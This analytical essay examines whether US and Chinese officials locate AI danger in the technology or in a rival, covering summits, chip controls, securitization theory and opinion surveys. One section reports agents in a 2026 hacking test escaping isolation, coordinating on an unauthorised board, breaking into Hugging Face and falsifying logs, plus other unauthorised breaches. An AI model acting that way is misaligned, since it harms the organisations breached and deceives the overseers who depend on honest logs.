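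Other measures in the plan would remain even without a rival state. One is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that terrorists and other hostile people of any nationality cannot simply buy the parts of a dangerous germ. Another is research on how to control AI models and on interpretability, which means working out why a model gives the answers it does. This research comes closest to treating the technology itself as a danger. But officials justified it largely because armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. They worried much less that such a system might harm its owner.

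Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became one of the administration's main voices on AI in 2026, and his statements place the danger both in the technology itself and in a rival state that holds it. Mueller's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (2026) reports that he sought a larger role after financial institutions warned that advanced models could expose weaknesses in critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to send each other money. In a May interview described in the Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said the Treasury was working with the eleven largest banks to repair such weaknesses. He was preparing for Anthropic's model Mythos and expected similar gains from Google and OpenAI. All three companies are American, so this danger did not depend on China having the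 better AI.

In the same interview, however, Bessent said he doubted there would be any talks with China about AI if China were leading. A month later he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news article on Senator Jim Banks' website. In *American Economic Statecraft in the 21st Century*, a speech to the Economic Club of New York that June, he listed AI with semiconductors and shipbuilding among "the sources of national power" and said that America must lead in each.

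Bessent spoke to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text that the Treasury released. He said that a new dialogue with China was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Such shared risks would exist even without China, because an American model could still go wrong. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

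These positions are compatible, because an official can fear accidents in any laboratory and still fear a rival's lead more. In June, Bessent ranked the danger from a rival first.

President Donald Trump gave less weight to danger from the technology itself. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a Manila Times report on his September summit with Xi Jinping, notes that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. At the summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration had by then begun to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. Trump and Bessent usually use the term for AI that already exists, so it doesn't show that they expect machines far more intelligent than people.

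### Chinese officials

Xi's public remarks name no adversary. At the White House on 24 September he stressed a duty to keep AI "under human control", according to Roll Call's *Amid surreal scenes, Trump flashes force and ‘friendship’ with China’s Xi* (2026). In Shenzhen two months later he told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes this wording from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. By both tests, the danger he describes lies in the technology.

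A government that reasoned about AI as Washington once reasoned about CFCs would propose limits, but China's foreign ministry has rejected a slowdown. One likely reason is that China is behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a trailing state is harder to draw into a pause than the leader. Chinese officials may also suspect that Americans who ask for a slower pace want to keep the US ahead.

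"Human control" can also mean several things. It may mean that engineers can switch a system off, or that a commander approves each attack. A government that censors what its citizens read may use the phrase to mean that AI should never produce answers the ruling party dislikes. Xi's words fit all three meanings, and the last has little to do with a danger that Americans share.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the United States and China agree on shared terms for AI risks, a modest but practical step. The two governments even use different names for their talks, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese side calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. An agreement to report a "serious incident" or a "loss of control" will not work if officials in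 one capital think the terms cover a hacked website and officials in the other think they cover nothing less serious than a blackout.

### Campaigners who want everyone to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, place the danger almost entirely in the technology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow a modern AI by training it rather than designing its aims, and that nobody can yet tell what aims the training has produced. They think a superintelligence with even slightly wrong aims would have no reason to keep people alive and would be able to get rid of them, whichever country built it.

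Yudkowsky and Soares think that every laboratory has a close to 100 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. If so, the additional danger that a rival might deliberately use its AI to do harm hardly matters, because the rival would not control it for long enough to do so. An official who accepted this would want the United States to stop even if China continued, because the United States would gain nothing by winning the race.

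Yudkowsky and Soares place the danger in the technology itself. If one superintelligence anywhere is enough to kill everyone, stopping alone would not save the United States, so they propose a worldwide ban, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than a handful of advanced chips. They accept that participating countries might have to destroy a data centre in a country that defied the ban, so the ban could still end in an armed clash.

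The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, requires less agreement about how likely disaster is. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its introduction mentions mass unemployment, lost liberties and risks to national security as well as extinction. Some of those dangers could come from a rival state, but the statement names no country, and the prohibition would apply equally to all.

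### Slower progress with chip controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes seriously both the danger from AI itself and the danger from a rival state that holds it. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of September 2026, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei also wants to keep the controls on chip sales to China. In January 2025 he wrote that well-enforced controls would largely determine whether one country or two had the most powerful AI.

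Combining chip controls with caution makes sense if, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argues, a lead over rivals gives time for caution, because chip controls lengthen that lead. But Amodei would use some of the lead now, while Aschenbrenner would extend it first.

Amodei's third step is difficult because Chinese officials would have to cooperate on the pace of AI with a country that was restricting their supply of chips at the same time. The wider the gap became, the less they would gain from careful development. Amodei could reply that China will not agree to anything until it sees that it cannot win. There is no good evidence on this yet, and his company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the answer. As one of the leaders, it would lose less than a newcomer from an agreement on pace, though it also gives up revenue whenever it delays a model.

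| Speaker | Danger in the technology | Danger in a rival | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Minor, mostly as unreliability | Main concern | Build faster, control chips |
| Trump (September 2026) | Largely dismissed | Main concern | Keep the lead, avoid new guardrails |
| Bessent (2026) | Shared risks from accidents | "Biggest risk" | Keep the lead, talk to China about safety |
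| Xi (2026) | AI outside human control | Not mentioned in public remarks on AI | Cooperate on safety, no slowdown |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Nearly all of it | Irrelevant, since nobody would keep control | A worldwide ban |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | Main concern | No country named | Prohibition until it is safe and wanted |
| Amodei (2026) | Serious | Serious | Slower progress, keep chip controls |

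### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 the danger from one's own AI became real. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as running programs and visiting websites. In July, during a test of hacking skills, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to know how the test would score them. According to VOA, the American state broadcaster, they also falsified logs to hide their actions. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly.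 Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

The agents were American and most of their known victims were in friendly countries, so these incidents would have happened even if China had not existed. They are the best public evidence that an AI can escape its limits at home. They are weak evidence about how American laboratories compare with Chinese ones, because American companies published reports and Chinese companies may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. They also fall far short of the loss of control that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, since the OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test and people were able to stop them.

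Leaders drew different lessons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that any AI-based attack now comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The break-in at Hugging Face does not fit that claim, because agents from a frontier laboratory carried it out. Bessent may have meant only intentional attacks, which a better defensive model could help stop, but staying at the frontier also creates some of the danger. Trump had dismissed fears about AI in September, but by mid-November he was speaking of "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully.

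### The agreement on an incident channel

Bessent was already describing Chinese-American talks about AI safety in May, before the July break-in, so the summer's incidents can explain at most what the talks came to focus on. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, recount that American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 25 September the White House said the countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

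Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel can work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on what it does not know. The two governments would then need to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to the job. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent entering computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would start with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A repeat of the Hugging Face break-in against a Chinese company would call for a message to Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but might not under Chan's.

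His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can report its own accident without admitting hostile intent, but it will not give notice of its own attack. The channel is therefore mostly useful for dangers from the technology itself, though it can also help a victim tell an accident from an attack by a rival.

Suppose that China finds an American agent in its electricity network and, knowing nothing else, thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it escaped and a 30 per cent chance that somebody sent it. Suppose also that Washington reports nine in ten of its accidents, and disguises three in ten of its attacks as accidents. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that Beijing gets a message is then

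0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72

If a message comes, the chance that the agent really escaped rises to 0.63 ÷ 0.72, or about 88 per cent. If no message comes, the chance of an accident is 0.07 ÷ 0.28, or 25 per cent.

The channel therefore makes an honest message reassuring even though the sender sometimes lies. It also makes silence more alarming. If a company took two days to notice that its agent had escaped, Beijing could think it was under attack, which is a strong reason to build the domestic reporting system before relying on the channel.

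### The week of 16 November

On Monday 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on chips. Washington already barred American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China. But Chinese companies could still train models by renting time on advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. The new measures were meant to stop this. Beijing warned the next day that it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

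On Thursday 19 November Trump spoke to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was "almost completely good" but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle it. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) covers the speech alongside the new chip limits. Trump was asking other governments not to restrain American companies three days after his own had restrained Chinese ones. That combination is what one would expect from a government that fears a rival's lead rather than the technology itself.

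Trump and Xi then met for about an hour. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Beijing's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, and did not mention chips. Bessent announced the main result on CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the leaders agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

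An interviewer asked Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit military AI and also win the race. Bessent replied that the two were "very different". He said that America had to stay ahead in the race and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, Epoch Times).

Bessent was right that the understanding requires the two countries to give up little. Their armed forces may still use AI to search drone footage, sort intelligence and recommend targets, and only the final decision on a major operation has to involve a person. Seven weeks earlier the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, and nothing that Bessent described would stop it. Like the Partial Test Ban, the limit leaves the useful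 part of the technology alone. It also rules out something dangerous to the owner, because a machine that launched a major attack by mistake would draw its own country into a war.

It is less certain how much the two leaders agreed on. volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that Beijing's account of the meeting does not mention limits on military systems. Washington had not explained what human involvement means, either. It could mean that a general approves a whole operation and leaves the machines to pick the targets, or that an officer must confirm every strike. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent described a broader agreement, but so far the evidence for it comes from the American side.

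Trump announced at the White House on Friday 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, because super intelligence "may be too super", but he gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China lead. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins".

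Trump's position was less contradictory than it sounds. He thought that the United States led in AI, that China was second, and that no other country was close. On that view, a deal between the two could cover nearly all of the danger, and a global regulator could look like more officials interfering with American firms. The remark about winning is harder to reconcile with the guardrails, because a large advantage for the winner makes any limit harder to accept.

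### How far the chip controls go

The chip policy also shows that fear of a rival does not fully explain American conduct. China could still buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second tier of AI chip, under licence. An official who cared only about denying China computing power would have banned the H200 as well. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish, and Trump acknowledged both views. On 20 November Trump said that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but that the Chinese would make their own if Americans did not sell to them.

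He argues that denial can strengthen a rival in the long run by giving it a reason to replace what it can no longer buy. Bessent pointed out that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, even though they could get licences, because they were trying to build their own supply of chips. He thought they were probably many years behind. If so, another American sale would do little to change China's plans, which weakens Trump's argument for selling. But Chinese companies may want their own chips because Washington has spent four years showing that it can cut them off.

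### What has happened since

Governments had put little of this into practice by early December. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The Straits Times reported at the time of the Shenzhen meeting that the two governments had agreed only in principle to explore sharing information about serious incidents, and had not settled the scope of the arrangement. This was a weaker commitment than Bessent had described nine days earlier, when he said they had agreed to establish a direct channel.

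Contacts between the armed forces went further, probably because they already had working groups. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a maritime group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to reduce the risk of unsafe encounters. The Shanghai meeting overlapped with the dispute over chips, which suggests that the dispute did not stop the military talks. A memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports these talks and remarks made on 1 December by Elbridge Colby, the US undersecretary of defense for policy, who said that Washington was not trying to strangle China but did insist on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within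 days, for the fourth time in a year.

### Shared harm and competition over capability

The two countries mostly agreed about accidents and disagreed about capability, as one would expect if governments restrict a technology when it endangers them too and compete over it when it mainly endangers their rival.

| Matter | Who would suffer the harm | Cost of a limit against the rival | Position in early December 2026 |
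|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe meetings of ships and aircraft | Both | Low | Regular talks, memorandum unfinished |
| An escaped AI agent in the other's systems | Both, if it leads to a crisis | Low | Channel agreed in principle |
| A major attack launched by AI alone | Both | Low | Agreed, by the American account |
| Advanced chips in Chinese hands | Mainly the United States, as Washington sees it | High for China, low for the United States | Washington acts alone, Beijing threatens to respond |
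| A superintelligence that nobody controls | Both, perhaps everyone | High | No limit on development |

The last row is the exception. Loss of control over a superintelligence is the largest harm that the two countries share, but they have not agreed to limit the work that could produce one. In the notation of the ozone game, *h* is the protection that a state would lose against its rival by holding back. It is small for every item they agreed on but may be enormous for superintelligence, and Trump and Bessent do not seem to think that the harm to their own country, *b*, is large enough to outweigh it. So shared harm alone has not been enough to produce an agreement.

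The trade deals made at the same summits are another reason for caution about the AI agreements. The two governments agreed on lower tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China promised to buy American soybeans and coal. Those deals can be explained without a common danger. Trump and Xi wanted to show results, and George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and could build trust. The AI agreements may also be a result of friendly relations between the two leaders. If so, they could disappear when relations sour, even if the countries still share the same dangers.

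Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that September's modest results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. This fits the theory of races fairly well. The agreements reached so far do not require either country to accept a position in the race that it dislikes.

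The planned exchange on testing models before release could put more pressure on the pattern. Each country would benefit if the other's models were less likely to escape, but a good test of dangerous abilities also shows how capable a model is, and officials worried about the rival will not want to reveal that. The two governments could begin by sharing methods and keeping the results to themselves, much as the United States once shared the design of locks for nuclear weapons without sharing the weapons. If they later exchanged results, each would give up a little secrecy about capability to make both sides safer. By early December there was no public sign that the two governments had begun.

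## Whether the description of the danger changes the policy

American officials describe AI as a race with China and mostly act as if they were in one. The description may cause the policy, because people who believe that a rival is about to defeat them will accept sacrifices and dangers they would otherwise refuse. Or the policy may come first, and companies that want to grow and agencies that want bigger budgets may cite China to get what they already wanted. In the first case, a change of language could change the policy, but in the second, the policy's supporters would soon find another reason for it.

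### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in a 1998 book. In their account, a speaker claims that a danger threatens the survival of something the audience values and is too urgent for ordinary politics. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or suspending normal rules. Otherwise, the issue stays in ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that the claim can succeed without being true, because the speaker only has to persuade the audience.

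Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with a good example. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the company Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. It told the president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. Wang was the speaker, Trump was the main audience, and the thing to protect was the United States. (Later that year Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the case for deterrence discussed earlier.)

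The theory predicts urgency wherever the speaker places the danger, but the measures differ.

| Step | Danger placed in a rival | Danger placed in the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speaker | Defence officials, contractors, some AI companies | Scientists, campaigners, some AI companies |
| Audience | One's own government and voters | Several governments at once |
| Thing to protect | The nation | Humanity, or each nation separately |
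| Exceptional measures | Crash programmes, export bans, relief from regulation | Bans on development, intrusive inspections |

Buzan and Wæver argued in 2009 that people rally more readily around a state or a civilisation than around humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that this may be because a state has a clearer opponent, which strengthens its people's sense of who they are. If so, a claim about danger from China will usually persuade Americans more easily than a claim about danger from AI itself, even when the evidence for both is equally good.

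### What studies of official language have found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells marked passages in their twenty-five American texts with thirty labels, such as "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often two labels appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "risk" 27 times and with "adversary" 18 times. Speakers who discussed an adversary were therefore far more likely to discuss militarization than regulation.

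These counts can't show whether the enemy or the military plan came first. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice between the languages of threat and risk seems to depend on the institution that is speaking. In a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, for example, 43.7 per cent of all the markings concerned militarization, as its subject would suggest. They also considered whether the choice depends on the president, but had too few texts to tell. An order that Trump signed in 2019 stressed protecting America's technological advantage, while one from 2020 mostly treated security as a side effect to manage.

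Calmer language did not bring calmer policy towards China either. President Biden's 2023 order on AI is cited as the main example of the language of risk, but his administration had cut off China's supply of the most advanced chips a year earlier.

*Mainframes* (2020), a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examines how often more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* described AI as a contest. The number of articles that did so grew, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan and seven years before the main American chip controls. American policy therefore hardened after the share had begun to fall. This is weak evidence against the idea that describing AI as a contest drives policy, because the count includes contests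 between companies as well as between states, and a few speeches to the right officials may matter more than hundreds of articles.

The researchers also sorted the descriptions by purpose. Most writers used the contest to explain what was happening, but some used it to argue for a change. In the United States, people from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department did this most often. All three groups could expect to gain money or authority from a race, though they were also among the people best placed to notice one.

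Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This language is persuasive because of old anxieties about technological backwardness, the Communist Party's concern for its own survival, and tension with other great powers. Zeng warns that this approach could also turn Chinese AI inward and harm the industry that Beijing wants to build.

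On this account, Beijing already wanted strong AI and chose security language to get others to help. The language still matters, because without it local officials and companies might have invested elsewhere. A leader can also name both dangers in one speech. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to master advanced chips and basic software, and warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI.

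### An experiment with messages about an arms race

Experiments can separate cause from effect better than studies of texts, because the researcher decides who reads what. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults that included an experiment. According to GovAI's chapter on it, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all participants first read a paragraph saying that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups.

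| Group | What it read next | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing more | – |
| Nationalist | The US should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a National Security Council official | Little |
| Risk of an arms race | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Elon Musk | Agreement with more military AI fell by 27 per cent |
| Common humanity | The same danger, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all | Little |

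Everyone then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

The nationalist message did not noticeably increase support for military AI, which counts against the idea that naming a rival is enough to make people demand acceleration. But all four groups, including the control group, had already read that a race was under way, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a message to that story and cannot show the effect of the story itself. It could also have failed to detect small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 500 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points between two such groups could easily be due to chance.

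The message about war worked with Musk's words but not with Hawking's. Perhaps an appeal to humanity softened the warning, or perhaps people gave more weight to Musk on this subject. The experiment changed the speaker and the argument together, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Many people saw no conflict between the two statements. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one opposed the other to the same degree. The group that read Musk's warning was again the exception, and its members were more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. GovAI's researchers concluded that anyone who warns the public about an arms race has to explain that military investment may make cooperation harder.

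### What Americans say about winning

Newer surveys cover leadership in AI but do not test different messages. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 adults questioned that spring rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. The same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or more. Support seems weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In June 2026, 43 per cent of 3,488 adults called American leadership extremely or very important, and 22 per cent called it not too important or not important at all.

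Support has not necessarily fallen. Another 34 per cent in the Pew survey said "somewhat important", bringing the total to 77 per cent, and a respondent who gave that answer might well have chosen a 6 or a 7 on RAND's scale.

Neither survey included a trade-off, which seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier poll reported by TIME, a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing to build ever more powerful AI, without domestic regulation, to compete with China, and both Republicans and Democrats supported some limits. A person can consistently want the United States to lead and want its companies to obey safety rules. RAND's analysts concluded that the public seems to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority, but they had not asked people to rank it against others.

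Two further results suggest that fear of Chinese AI is not the main reason Americans care about leading. RAND's analysts found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about China. They inferred that worry about China's lead comes from general attitudes to China. In Pew's figures, 36 per cent of Americans say that China is ahead in AI and 12 per cent say that the United States is. Republicans are more likely than Democrats both to say that America is ahead (17 per cent against 9) and to say that leading is extremely or very important (54 against 34). If fear of being behind created the wish to win, the group more inclined to think America leads should care less about leading. Men and women differ in the same way. These are comparisons between groups, and individuals within them may reason differently.

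The public may also be the wrong audience to study, because voters did not have to approve the chip controls. Wang and others had to persuade a few hundred officials and members of Congress, and nobody has run an experiment on that group that would establish whether the description of the danger changes the policy.

### Companies that gain from a race

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, presents technology companies as promoters of the story that America is in an AI race with China. The Transformer article, by one of the four, gives much of their evidence. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators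 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned them that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than thirty times, and gives competition with China as a reason for more data centres, more use of AI by government, and looser copyright rules on training data. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, industry lobbyists had earlier cited competition with China to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills and a bill on AI accountability. People who cite the danger from China to oppose rules on subjects as different as privacy, competition and copyright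 probably opposed the rules first.

If China did not exist, much of the acceleration would remain, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be trying to beat each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race to AGI that really exists is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States. Amodei's proposal that companies coordinate on pace is aimed at this race, which a friendlier description of China would not slow.

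Senators sometimes shared the companies' assumptions without any argument about China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, describes a common belief that American AI companies do necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. A senator who believes this will hesitate to restrain the companies, whoever the rival is.

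Profit doesn't fully explain why people tell the race story. The article concedes that some of them have real concerns. It also discloses that the main funder of its publisher, Transformer, paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's China policy, which gives Transformer a stake in the subject. Axios reporters found in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Officials speaking on background still have an audience, but these officials had less reason to exaggerate than a company seeking a contract, and their actions matched what they said.

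The chip controls are even harder to explain by profit. They closed a large market to Nvidia and to the data-centre company Oracle. AI Now's researchers call the race a double-edged sword for such firms. If companies simply got the policy they paid for, Washington would probably not have restricted Nvidia's sales.

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis, argues that the United States restricted chip sales to China because officials found it harder to tell civilian from military uses. Since the 1990s, American policy had been to let China buy technology for civilian use and to refuse sales that would directly and significantly help its armed forces. In Kot's account, this distinction became harder to make as the Chinese state increased its control over private companies and as civilian and military industry became more closely linked.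 Washington eventually stopped judging individual buyers and restricted advanced chips for the whole country. Kot relies on a single case and warns that simple contrasts between American markets and Chinese state capitalism can mislead. But the explanation, which depends on neither rhetoric nor profit, accounts well for the timing of the controls and for Washington's willingness to hurt Nvidia.

Chinese officials can reason about American companies in much the same way. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security that November, and Google ended its long-standing ban on AI for weapons in February 2025. These changes have made it harder for Chinese officials to tell an American chatbot company from a defence supplier.

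### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Chip policy is a rough test, because American leaders kept describing AI as a race with China while the policy changed. In his January 2025 farewell address, Biden said that America, not China, must lead in AI. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. But Biden's officials cited the race as a reason to keep American chips out of China, while Trump's adviser David Sacks cited it as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible, so that the world would come to depend on it. Nvidia also said that America wins by sharing its technology. Phenomenal World (2025), an online magazine, links the change to business, saying that American technology companies had earned what they could under the hardware controls and wanted customers abroad.

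If the same description of the danger can justify both selling chips and withholding them, it does not determine the policy. Interests seem to influence the choice more, but they do not fully explain it either, because in November 2026 Washington cut off Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in other countries' data centres, at some cost to American suppliers.

The range of choices did not vary. Neither administration proposed that the United States and China both limit the development of frontier models. The main effect of the race story may be to make joint restriction seem foolish before anyone has examined it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Her remark supports both the view that interests shape policy and the view that descriptions of the danger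 do, because interests explain who invokes China and invoking it helps explain why others agree.

A better test would need a period in which the language changed while the interests stayed the same. Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" in late 2026 may provide such a period. The description will have mattered if federal policy on safety tests or the pace of development now changes while the companies' finances and lobbying stay much the same, but not if officials drop the word "race" and still oppose every limit. Archives could also show whether officials had settled on the chip controls before or after they came to believe that AGI was near. Experiments on officials and legislators should include a control group that reads nothing about a race, and should ask participants what they would give up to win it.

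Chinese officials hear the race story too, as Werner observed, and cannot tell whether an American company believes it or only wants to avoid regulation. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is one remark, and the participant may have overstated the difficulty, but it suggests how American talk of a race could start one even if nobody in China was racing before. Rendall and colleagues also see this danger. Experts writing for a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics made a similar argument in June 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think the idea of an arms race is powerful less because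 it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself.

### Whether security warnings help restriction

People who want limits on AI disagree about whether to call it a security threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see some advantages in doing so. A government that fears AI-designed germs may require its companies to build in safeguards and screen orders for DNA, which also protects people in other countries. A government that fears Chinese spies may force its laboratories to guard their models better, which also keeps the models from terrorists. They note that states dismantled their biological weapons for national security and only later negotiated a treaty. On this view, a government can start with its own safety and then cooperate on the dangers it cannot handle alone.

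They also see how the same concern can go wrong, since a government that thinks mainly about defeating a rival is likely to put AI into its armed forces, spend more on development and take less care. They therefore think that the danger a speaker describes and the measures that follow matter more than whether the speaker wants to protect a nation or humanity. They reached this judgement by reasoning from past cases and did not measure any policy's effects.

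They prefer ordinary regulation wherever it is enough. Governments can require companies to report how they train and test their largest models without arguing that human survival is at stake, and regulators already require similar reports from drug makers and airlines. A system in which governments registered, monitored and controlled every AI above a certain capability would probably need that argument. Campaigners for a worldwide ban on superintelligence can therefore hardly avoid warning about human survival, though such warnings would do little for campaigners who want modest rules.

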